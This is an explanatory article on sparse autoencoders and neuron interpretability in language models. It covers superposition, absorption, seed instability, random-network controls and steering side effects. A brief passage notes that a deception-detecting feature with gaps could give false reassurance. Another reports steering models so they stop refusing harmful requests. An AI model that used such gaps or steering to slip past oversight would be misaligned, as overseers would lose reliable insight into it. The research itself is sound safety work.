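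d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Neither neuron represents a single feature. The first neuron's activation rises with Arabic and falls with DNA and code, while the second neuron's activation rises with DNA and falls with code.

A later layer can still read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and replacing negative results with 0. The table shows the resulting values if every active feature has a strength of 1.

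| Active features | Activations | Arabic reading | DNA reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so it has room for many almost perpendicular directions, which interfere much less.

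Recovering the features from the activations requires an additional assumption, because two activations cannot determine three feature strengths. For example, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activations, since adding equal amounts of all three features changes nothing. If we assume that as few features as possible are active, the answer is (1, 1, 0).

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training networks without superposition, in some cases letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but splits its probability equally among the other three words the rest of the time, and its average loss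 is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The example also shows that a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder's equations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Let x be the list of activations in one layer at one token. An SAE with F features computes

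fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ) and x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where the sum runs over all F features. The encoder weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ determine when feature i is active, dᵢ is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

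Suppose only one feature is present, with strength s and a direction of length 1. The SAE's best activation f minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. The penalty removes weak activity, as intended, but also makes the remaining activations too small. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

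The beta-VAE and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) make nearly opposite assumptions. The beta-VAE compressed the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites picture into ten dimensions, which its prior encourages to be independent. A few dimensions were enough because the same properties, such as position, size and rotation, describe every picture. In text, a feature such as DNA or Arabic is irrelevant to most passages. An SAE might therefore expand 512 activations into 4,096 features, nearly all of which are 0 at any given token. It requires the features to be rarely active, but not independent.

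### Rating the features of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One of the researchers scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The score depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the words that the feature made more likely. To avoid judging from the top examples alone, he divided each unit's activity into 11 bands of equal width and scored bands separately, covering 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant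 that he could not form a hypothesis. This is a large difference, but it relies on the judgement of one person, who worked on the study. The explanations also fitted weak activations less well than strong ones.

One feature responded to DNA sequences, and its activity had a correlation of 0.8 with a simple formula for detecting them. Most of the disagreements were sequences that the formula had missed, for instance because they contained spaces. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the rest of a sequence. A separately trained model had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two. The most similar neuron in the original model rarely responded to DNA.

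To find out how much the features leave out, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. The share of the layer's contribution that survives is

1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss)/(loss with layer set to zero − normal loss).

If the normal loss were 3.00, setting the layer to zero raised it to 4.00, and the reconstruction raised it to 3.21, the reconstruction would avoid 79 percent of the increase from zeroing the layer. Bricken and colleagues report this share for their main SAE. The SAE with 131,072 features reached 94.5 percent, but a larger dictionary (set of features) takes more work to interpret. Each further percentage point may also require many more features, because the remaining ones are rarer.

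### Automated descriptions

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2023 using a language model to describe a feature from passages that activate it, and then to predict its activity elsewhere from the description alone. Bricken and colleagues adapted the method for their features using Anthropic's Claude. They tested each description by predicting the feature's activity on every token of 60 new nine-token snippets. Features scored well above neurons. They also tested whether the descriptions fitted the features' effects on the output, by having Claude use a description to judge whether the feature made a given token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

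Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting every activation of 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. Later researchers therefore turned to cheaper tests. In "detection", the model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model reads passages in which either the activating tokens or the wrong tokens are marked, and decides which markings are correct.

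These tests measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the language model uses the feature. They can also miss errors in the description. For example, if no test passage contains "coffin", the tests will not show that a "coffee" feature also responds to that word.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token.

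Some features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another was active on the names of functions that added numbers, including functions that did so only by calling another function. When the researchers gave the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and set this feature to five times its maximum activation, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned a sum. This is good evidence that the feature affects how the model interprets code, although steering one feature can also disturb other concepts.

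Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well descriptions of features and neurons fitted the text that activated them, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Randomly chosen features scored higher than neurons. Most features were also not simply copies of neurons, since 82 percent of those tested had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Their reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active across 10 million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that isolating a concept mentioned once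 in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live features.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

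Feature splitting can reveal distinctions that researchers did not expect a model to make. A larger dictionary, for example, led Bricken and colleagues to notice that their model distinguishes kinds of base64. But splitting does not show how many features the model has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers choose the size of the dictionary, while the number of features in the network is unknown.

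Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more harmful effect in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which had its own feature.

The penalty on activity can keep a feature from activating on a word it applies to. Suppose the activations for "short" are p + c, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the rest of the word's meaning. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. An SAE could represent the word with two features, p and c, at a penalty of 2λ, or with a single feature in the direction p + c, whose length is √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so training pushes the SAE toward the single feature. The "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short" because its direction is already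 included. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

Ablation experiments confirmed that the "short" feature had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. Removing the part of the feature's direction that lay along "starts with S" before the ablation eliminated the effect. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another.

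The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. No SAE feature detected first letters as well as a linear probe. A first-letter feature that misses a few words starting with S does little harm, but a deception feature with similar gaps could give false reassurance. Top activating examples would not reveal the gaps, because they show only where a feature is active.

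### Different seeds, different features

Changing only the random seed can also change the features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

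SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 percent. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on detection. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not provide a complete list of the features a model uses.

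How much SAEs trained with different seeds disagree depends on their design. Earlier studies found more than 90 percent agreement for smaller SAEs on GPT-2 that used the penalty on activity instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found that the penalty gave more stable features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reported that one measure of consistency between seeds on GPT-2 was 0.86 with the penalty and 0.79 with TopK, at about 32 active features per token. TopK reconstructed the activations slightly better, so lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean more reproducible features.

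### Plausible features from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so it is a useful control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

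In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token in a trained model's input with fresh random numbers, so that the same word never produced the same input twice.

The structure may come partly from the text. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. A random network also responds consistently to a given word, so an SAE can easily find a feature for that word.

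However, the features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones, but they argue that a high average score for descriptions does not demonstrate this.

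*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) extends this criticism to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper cites Heap and colleagues on SAEs and adds its own demonstration, using a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. A standard correction should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success calls for a comparison with a random network, which the paper recommends as routine.

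### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* was similarly sceptical about current SAEs, but allowed that a future version might be more useful.

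The comparison favours probes in one respect, because people can name and label harmful intent in advance. A probe learns directly from those labels, whereas an SAE's features are fixed before anyone chooses the task. Kenny Peng and others argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The feature for base64-encoded text is a small example of such a discovery, since a probe could have found it only if someone had already thought to look for it.

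### Evidence for stable features

Some researchers have replied that the unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, unstable features might still span the same plane in activation space in two SAEs, but along different axes, much as any rotation of Valpola's Gaussian sources fitted his data equally well.

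*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds every activation vector from at most K "atomic" features, out of a fixed set of M. It proves that if every combination of K features can occur, any smaller set that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least 2K features at once. As an analogy, the paper describes a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". That person would need two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", to describe a tree on its own, so separate words for the two things are more economical.

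Actual SAEs probably have far fewer than M features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, with the most common feature first. Under further assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with m features recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, for example, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of features that the theorem covers. SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

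To test the theory, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6 percent of the directions for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

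The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough, and Peng and colleagues found cases of this. The table shows the share of examples on which the feature closest to "starts with a" was active in each of three dictionaries for the Gemini model.

| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
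| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the general feature on most of those examples, much as the "short" feature did in Gemma. The largest dictionary had both the general feature and features for the particular prefixes. The general feature also stopped losing examples when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that splitting came mainly from allowing too few active features.

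This is the best evidence so far that some SAE features do not depend on the choice of dictionary size. It does not contradict the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama, because Peng and colleagues compared dictionary sizes and training texts instead of seeds, and for their main figures they required only the decoder directions to match. Matching the features' activity gave somewhat lower figures of 60 and 66 percent.

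An embedding model summarises a whole text, but most of the objections concern language model activations at individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest studying those activations next. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption in language models became more common as dictionaries grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, so it is not yet clear that larger dictionaries would reverse it in these models.

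Agreement between the two embedding models was also limited. Of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini dictionary, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the Nemotron dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. Peng and colleagues speculate that different models, and perhaps people, arrive at the same concepts because sparse descriptions favour them.

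## A test with four known concepts in two language models

Most evaluations of language model features consider one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from four known concepts, much as a program drew the dSprites images from five settings. This let them apply disentanglement scores to features from trained language models and check whether changing one concept left the other three alone. The features did well on most of the scores, but changing one concept usually changed at least one of the others.

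### Building the sentences and choosing the extractors

The researchers used a grammar, a set of rules for filling sentence templates with words, to generate more than 382,000 training sentences. Each has a label for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy.

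By default the concepts were independent. In the main experiments, Mueller and colleagues made positive sentiment more common in science sentences, raising the correlation between the two in steps from 0 to 1. They changed only the feature extractors' training data, not the language models, and the 1,007 test sentences had no built-in correlations. An extractor that had merged "science" with "positive" would therefore do badly on the test. Using uncorrelated test sentences also avoids one of the problems that Joshi and colleagues found, in which correlated factors inflate the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

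Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (roughly 2 billion). The first two were the ReLU SAE, which is the standard version with a penalty on activity, and the TopK SAE. The third, SpADE, activates features according to how close the activations lie to stored points, which suits concepts with irregular shapes in activation space. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the differences between two sentences' activations. They compared these with single neurons, an untrained SAE, public SAEs trained on natural text, and linear probes trained on the labels.

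### One concept per feature, many features per concept

To compute the MCC, the researchers used the training data to find the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense". They then measured each selected feature's correlation with the label on the test sentences and averaged these correlations.

Probes did best by a wide margin, as expected of a method that uses labels. Their scores were fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts, but above that most extractors, including the probes, got worse. When the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes again led, but their scores dropped sharply at 0.9. SSAEs were generally the best of the unsupervised extractors trained on these sentences, and their scores held steady until the correlation reached 1. On Gemma, though, they did not beat the public SAEs.

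All the SAEs scored well below 1. Each probe on a whole layer identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the low scores did not come from the language models. An extended version of the DCI scores showed that the problem was low completeness, with each concept spread over several features. Disentanglement was high, since most features tracked only one concept, and a simple predictor could recover every concept from the features.

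Spreading a concept across several features lowers the MCC because each feature covers only some of the concept's examples. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and ten features are each active on a different tenth of those sentences. Each feature is active only on past-tense sentences, and the ten together identify them without error, but the correlation between any one feature and the label is only 0.23.

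To estimate how many features each concept needed, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only k features. For most SAEs, accuracy improved little beyond about ten features. For ReLU SAEs, it was still improving between 10 and 50, perhaps because about half of their features were active at once, compared with less than 3 percent for TopK SAEs.

### Changing one concept and measuring the others

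If most features track a single concept, changing a feature should mainly affect that concept. The steering experiment tested this:

1. Choose the top feature for a concept value, such as "science".
2. Set it to five times its highest activation in the training data and let the language model continue from there.
3. Use probes on the final layer to measure how the probability of every concept value changes.

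Steering generally raised the target value, but it also changed many values of unrelated concepts, even with SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated data.

Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-probability of value j when the researchers steer the feature for value i. They defined two scores:

selectivity of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ| and independence of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|.

The sums leave out other values of the same concept because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. Selectivity is high if the feature affects little besides its target, and independence is high if other concepts' features have little effect on that target. The table gives the average for each SAE.

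| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

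A selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. The total is this high partly because it covers seven to nine values, each of which changes on average 37 to 48 percent as much as the target. It also counts a shift in tense twice, once for "past" and once for "present". Even so, these are large side effects for features that had looked specific to one concept. The best features were much more selective, with values of up to 2.74 on Pythia and 1.21 on Gemma.

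Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying a box of pencils. With the science feature of a TopK SAE turned up, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the SAE had been trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always appeared together, it wrote about a "brave" girl with a heart condition.

### Effects that add up but miss their target

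Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. If the features interacted, their joint effect should have differed from the sum of their separate effects, but it hardly did. Across all the SAEs and both models, the sum predicted the actual change with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

Here is a made-up example of how effects can add without being selective. The numbers are changes in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

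| Feature turned up | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Positive feature | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Both | +3.6 | +3.2 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features do not interact. But turning up the science feature alone raises the chance of positive sentiment from 50 to 77 percent.

This pattern follows from linear algebra. Suppose a probe measures positive sentiment as w·h, where h is the vector of activations, and steering adds the science feature's direction d₁ and another feature's direction d₂. The sentiment score then changes by w·d₁ + w·d₂. The two effects always add, but the science feature leaves the score unchanged only if w·d₁ = 0. Near-perfect additivity is therefore close to guaranteed for SSAEs, which work on the same final layer as the probes. It is more informative for the other SAEs, because several nonlinear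 layers lie between their features and the probes.

Additivity is still useful. Someone who had measured the side effects in the table could cancel the unwanted change in sentiment by turning the positive feature down slightly while turning the science feature up. InterFaceGAN corrected for age and gender in a similar way.

### Why good scores did not predict selective steering

One possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that produce it in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features from Gemma 2 separately for each role and found that few scored highly on both. Detectors were mostly in early layers and producers in late ones. One early feature was active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no recognisable effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school".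 A late feature made the model write coherent sentences about hair, although its activity did not match the word "hair" at all.

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on 500 concepts, one at a time. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.08 and SAE steering 0.19. SAE steering scored 0.29 in Arad and colleagues' own set-up, and 0.55 after they discarded features with little effect on the output.

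However, in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to topic labels on Stack Exchange posts and found that these features steered well, even without checking how they affected the output. The results came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, but stayed below those of prompting. When the labels are good, the features that detect a concept may therefore be more likely to control it too.

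The distinction also cannot fully explain the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found. They chose features in two ways, by correlation with the labels and by a gradient calculation that estimates each feature's effect on the final-layer probe. The second method, which picks features for control rather than detection, produced much larger effects but slightly lower selectivity. A feature can evidently have a strong effect on its target and still affect other concepts.

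A third possibility is that the language model itself links the concepts. Its original training text was not balanced like the artificial sentences, so it may have learned, for example, that news stories are usually in the past tense. Later layers could then change the tense when someone steers a "news" feature, even if the feature represents only news. The experiment does not distinguish this from a fault in the features.

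### Learning from differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders*, the 2025 paper that introduced SSAEs, starts from pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three of them change. If the language model represents concepts as directions that add together, subtracting one phrase's activations from the other's cancels the concepts the phrases share. The SSAE then reconstructs only the difference, using as few features as possible.

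The approach resembles the earlier work on pairs of pictures that differ in a few factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* proves that the method recovers the changing concepts, up to order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. The concepts may be correlated, but for any two of them, some pairs must differ in the first but not the second, and others in the second but not the first.

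Suppose that only the domain changes in 10 percent of pairs, only the sentiment in another 10 percent, and both in the remaining 80 percent. With a separate feature for each concept, the average number of active features is 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.8. If a combined "science and positive" feature replaces the sentiment feature, a change in sentiment alone takes two features, the combined one minus the science one, and the average rises to 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.9. Separate features therefore keep the average lower even though the concepts usually change together. This advantage would disappear if they always did.

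If domain and sentiment always changed in the same proportion, however, the combined feature could represent both changes by itself, and the average would fall to 1.1. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The four concepts of Mueller and colleagues are categories, so the proof does not strictly cover them, although the activations for "positive" presumably vary with the wording.

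In the original tests on Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE's advantage was clearest on a data set with two correlated concepts, where each pair changed only one of them. The SSAE had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. Without the correlation, the gap between the SSAE and ordinary SAEs was much smaller. For changes of language, the SSAE scored 0.91 and the best ordinary SAE 0.86. On prompts about refusing requests, the SSAE scored 0.62, the best ordinary SAE 0.61 and the probe 0.90.

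Better recovery did not reliably make steering more selective. With a training correlation of 0.9, the SSAE had the highest average selectivity on Pythia, at 0.62, but on Gemma it scored only 0.25, no better than the ReLU SAE.

### Limits, and a test on ordinary behaviour

The test used two small language models, short artificial sentences and only four concepts, all categorical. The researchers used only one feature for each concept value, which is common practice but an odd choice for concepts spread over about ten features. They checked the probes on ordinary sentences, and the probes may be less reliable on the activations produced by setting a feature to five times its usual maximum.

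Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found similar side effects under more realistic conditions. They steered Gemma-2-2B and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to reduce bias, reduce false statements, or stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They used five methods that derive a direction from contrasting examples, without SAEs, and measured how the models' answers changed on 18 data sets.

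Steering against answers that contradicted a supplied text made Gemma agree with left-leaning opinions more often and Llama with right-leaning ones. Steering against bias closed less than 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score, yet it unpredictably changed how often Gemma and Qwen made things up. Steering barely affected reasoning, with average changes below 2 percentage points. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases often reduced the side effects but did not remove them.

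These results make it unlikely that side effects are limited to SAEs or artificial sentences. But they are harder to interpret, because behaviours such as refusing requests and flattering users may be related, so changing one might legitimately affect the other. Mueller and colleagues' grammar avoids this ambiguity in the test data because it can combine any tense with any domain.

The problem also occurs in larger models. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model along directions for mathematical concepts. On prompts that did not concern particular concepts, 48 of 53 directions moved their own concept the right way. But when the researchers steered towards a broad concept on texts about a narrower one that falls under it, the broad concept had a median rank of only 17th to 48th among 136 concepts, ranked by how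 far each moved.

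## Can single neurons be read directly?

Most of the features in the four-concept test came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train after the language model is finished. The alternative is to interpret the network's own neurons. Researchers did this in the early 2010s, then largely gave up when they found that many neurons responded to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had misled the field. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had himself helped make the case against interpreting neurons. Later studies support part of his argument, but it is less clear how much of a model's behavior readable neurons explain.

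### Faces, cats and a random rotation

In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a very large autoencoder on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its neurons responded to human faces and another to cat faces. The human face neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for labelling every image "not a face". For this neuron, activation maximisation, the search for the input that activates a neuron most, produced a picture that looked like a face.

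Le and colleagues picked out a few successful neurons from a huge network. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues instead examined every unit in a layer. They measured how much each unit's active regions overlapped with regions people had labelled, using the same score Bau later applied to GANs. Many units matched an object, a material or a texture.

They then asked whether the neurons themselves mattered, or whether any set of directions would have done as well. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the output is g(f(x)). Multiplying the activations by a random rotation matrix Q gives a new set of units, Qf(x). The transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so

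g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x)).

If a network rotates a layer's activations and reverses the rotation before the next layer, it classifies every image exactly as before. But in AlexNet, an image classifier, the rotated units matched far fewer concepts than the original ones.

Suppose one neuron is active only for dogs and another only for wheels, so a dog gives (1, 0) and a wheel gives (0, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) for the dog and (0.71, 0.71) for the wheel. The first new unit responds equally to both, so neither "dog" nor "wheel" describes it, although the two units together contain the same information as before.

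The rotation made a difference, so meaning is not spread evenly over all directions. The original axes are probably special because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which lets a neuron activate for only one kind of input. The rotated version is just as accurate, which shows that a network can be accurate without having nameable units.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations were easier to understand than its neurons and accounted for more of what the network does. Principal components are a rotation of the neurons, so a well-chosen rotation may make directions easier to interpret, even though a random one makes them harder to interpret. Neurons do not have an advantage over random directions in every network. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues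 found that annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

### The evidence that turned researchers away

The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Cammarata and others added a second case in *Zoom In* (2020), where a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in a later layer. They took this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its features represents unrelated features with the same neurons. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret.

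Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median interpretability score was 0 out of 14. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 percent of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Both figures depended on more than the neurons themselves. The first came from a very small model, and the second also depended on how well the describing model could find a pattern and put it into words. But they made it seem reasonable to break up activations with a sparse autoencoder before interpreting them.

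### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread both examples from InceptionV1. *推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how Cammarata re-examined them. The image that activates a neuron most can mislead because the search for it relies on shortcuts. The training photographs contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur often appear in the result. Cammarata constrained the search to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what pushed the neuron in the negative direction.

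On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The flames and spray are the most useful evidence, because nobody would expect a cat or car detector to respond to them. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and pass that information on to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, as one should if the feature were stored there. He knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition of this kind.

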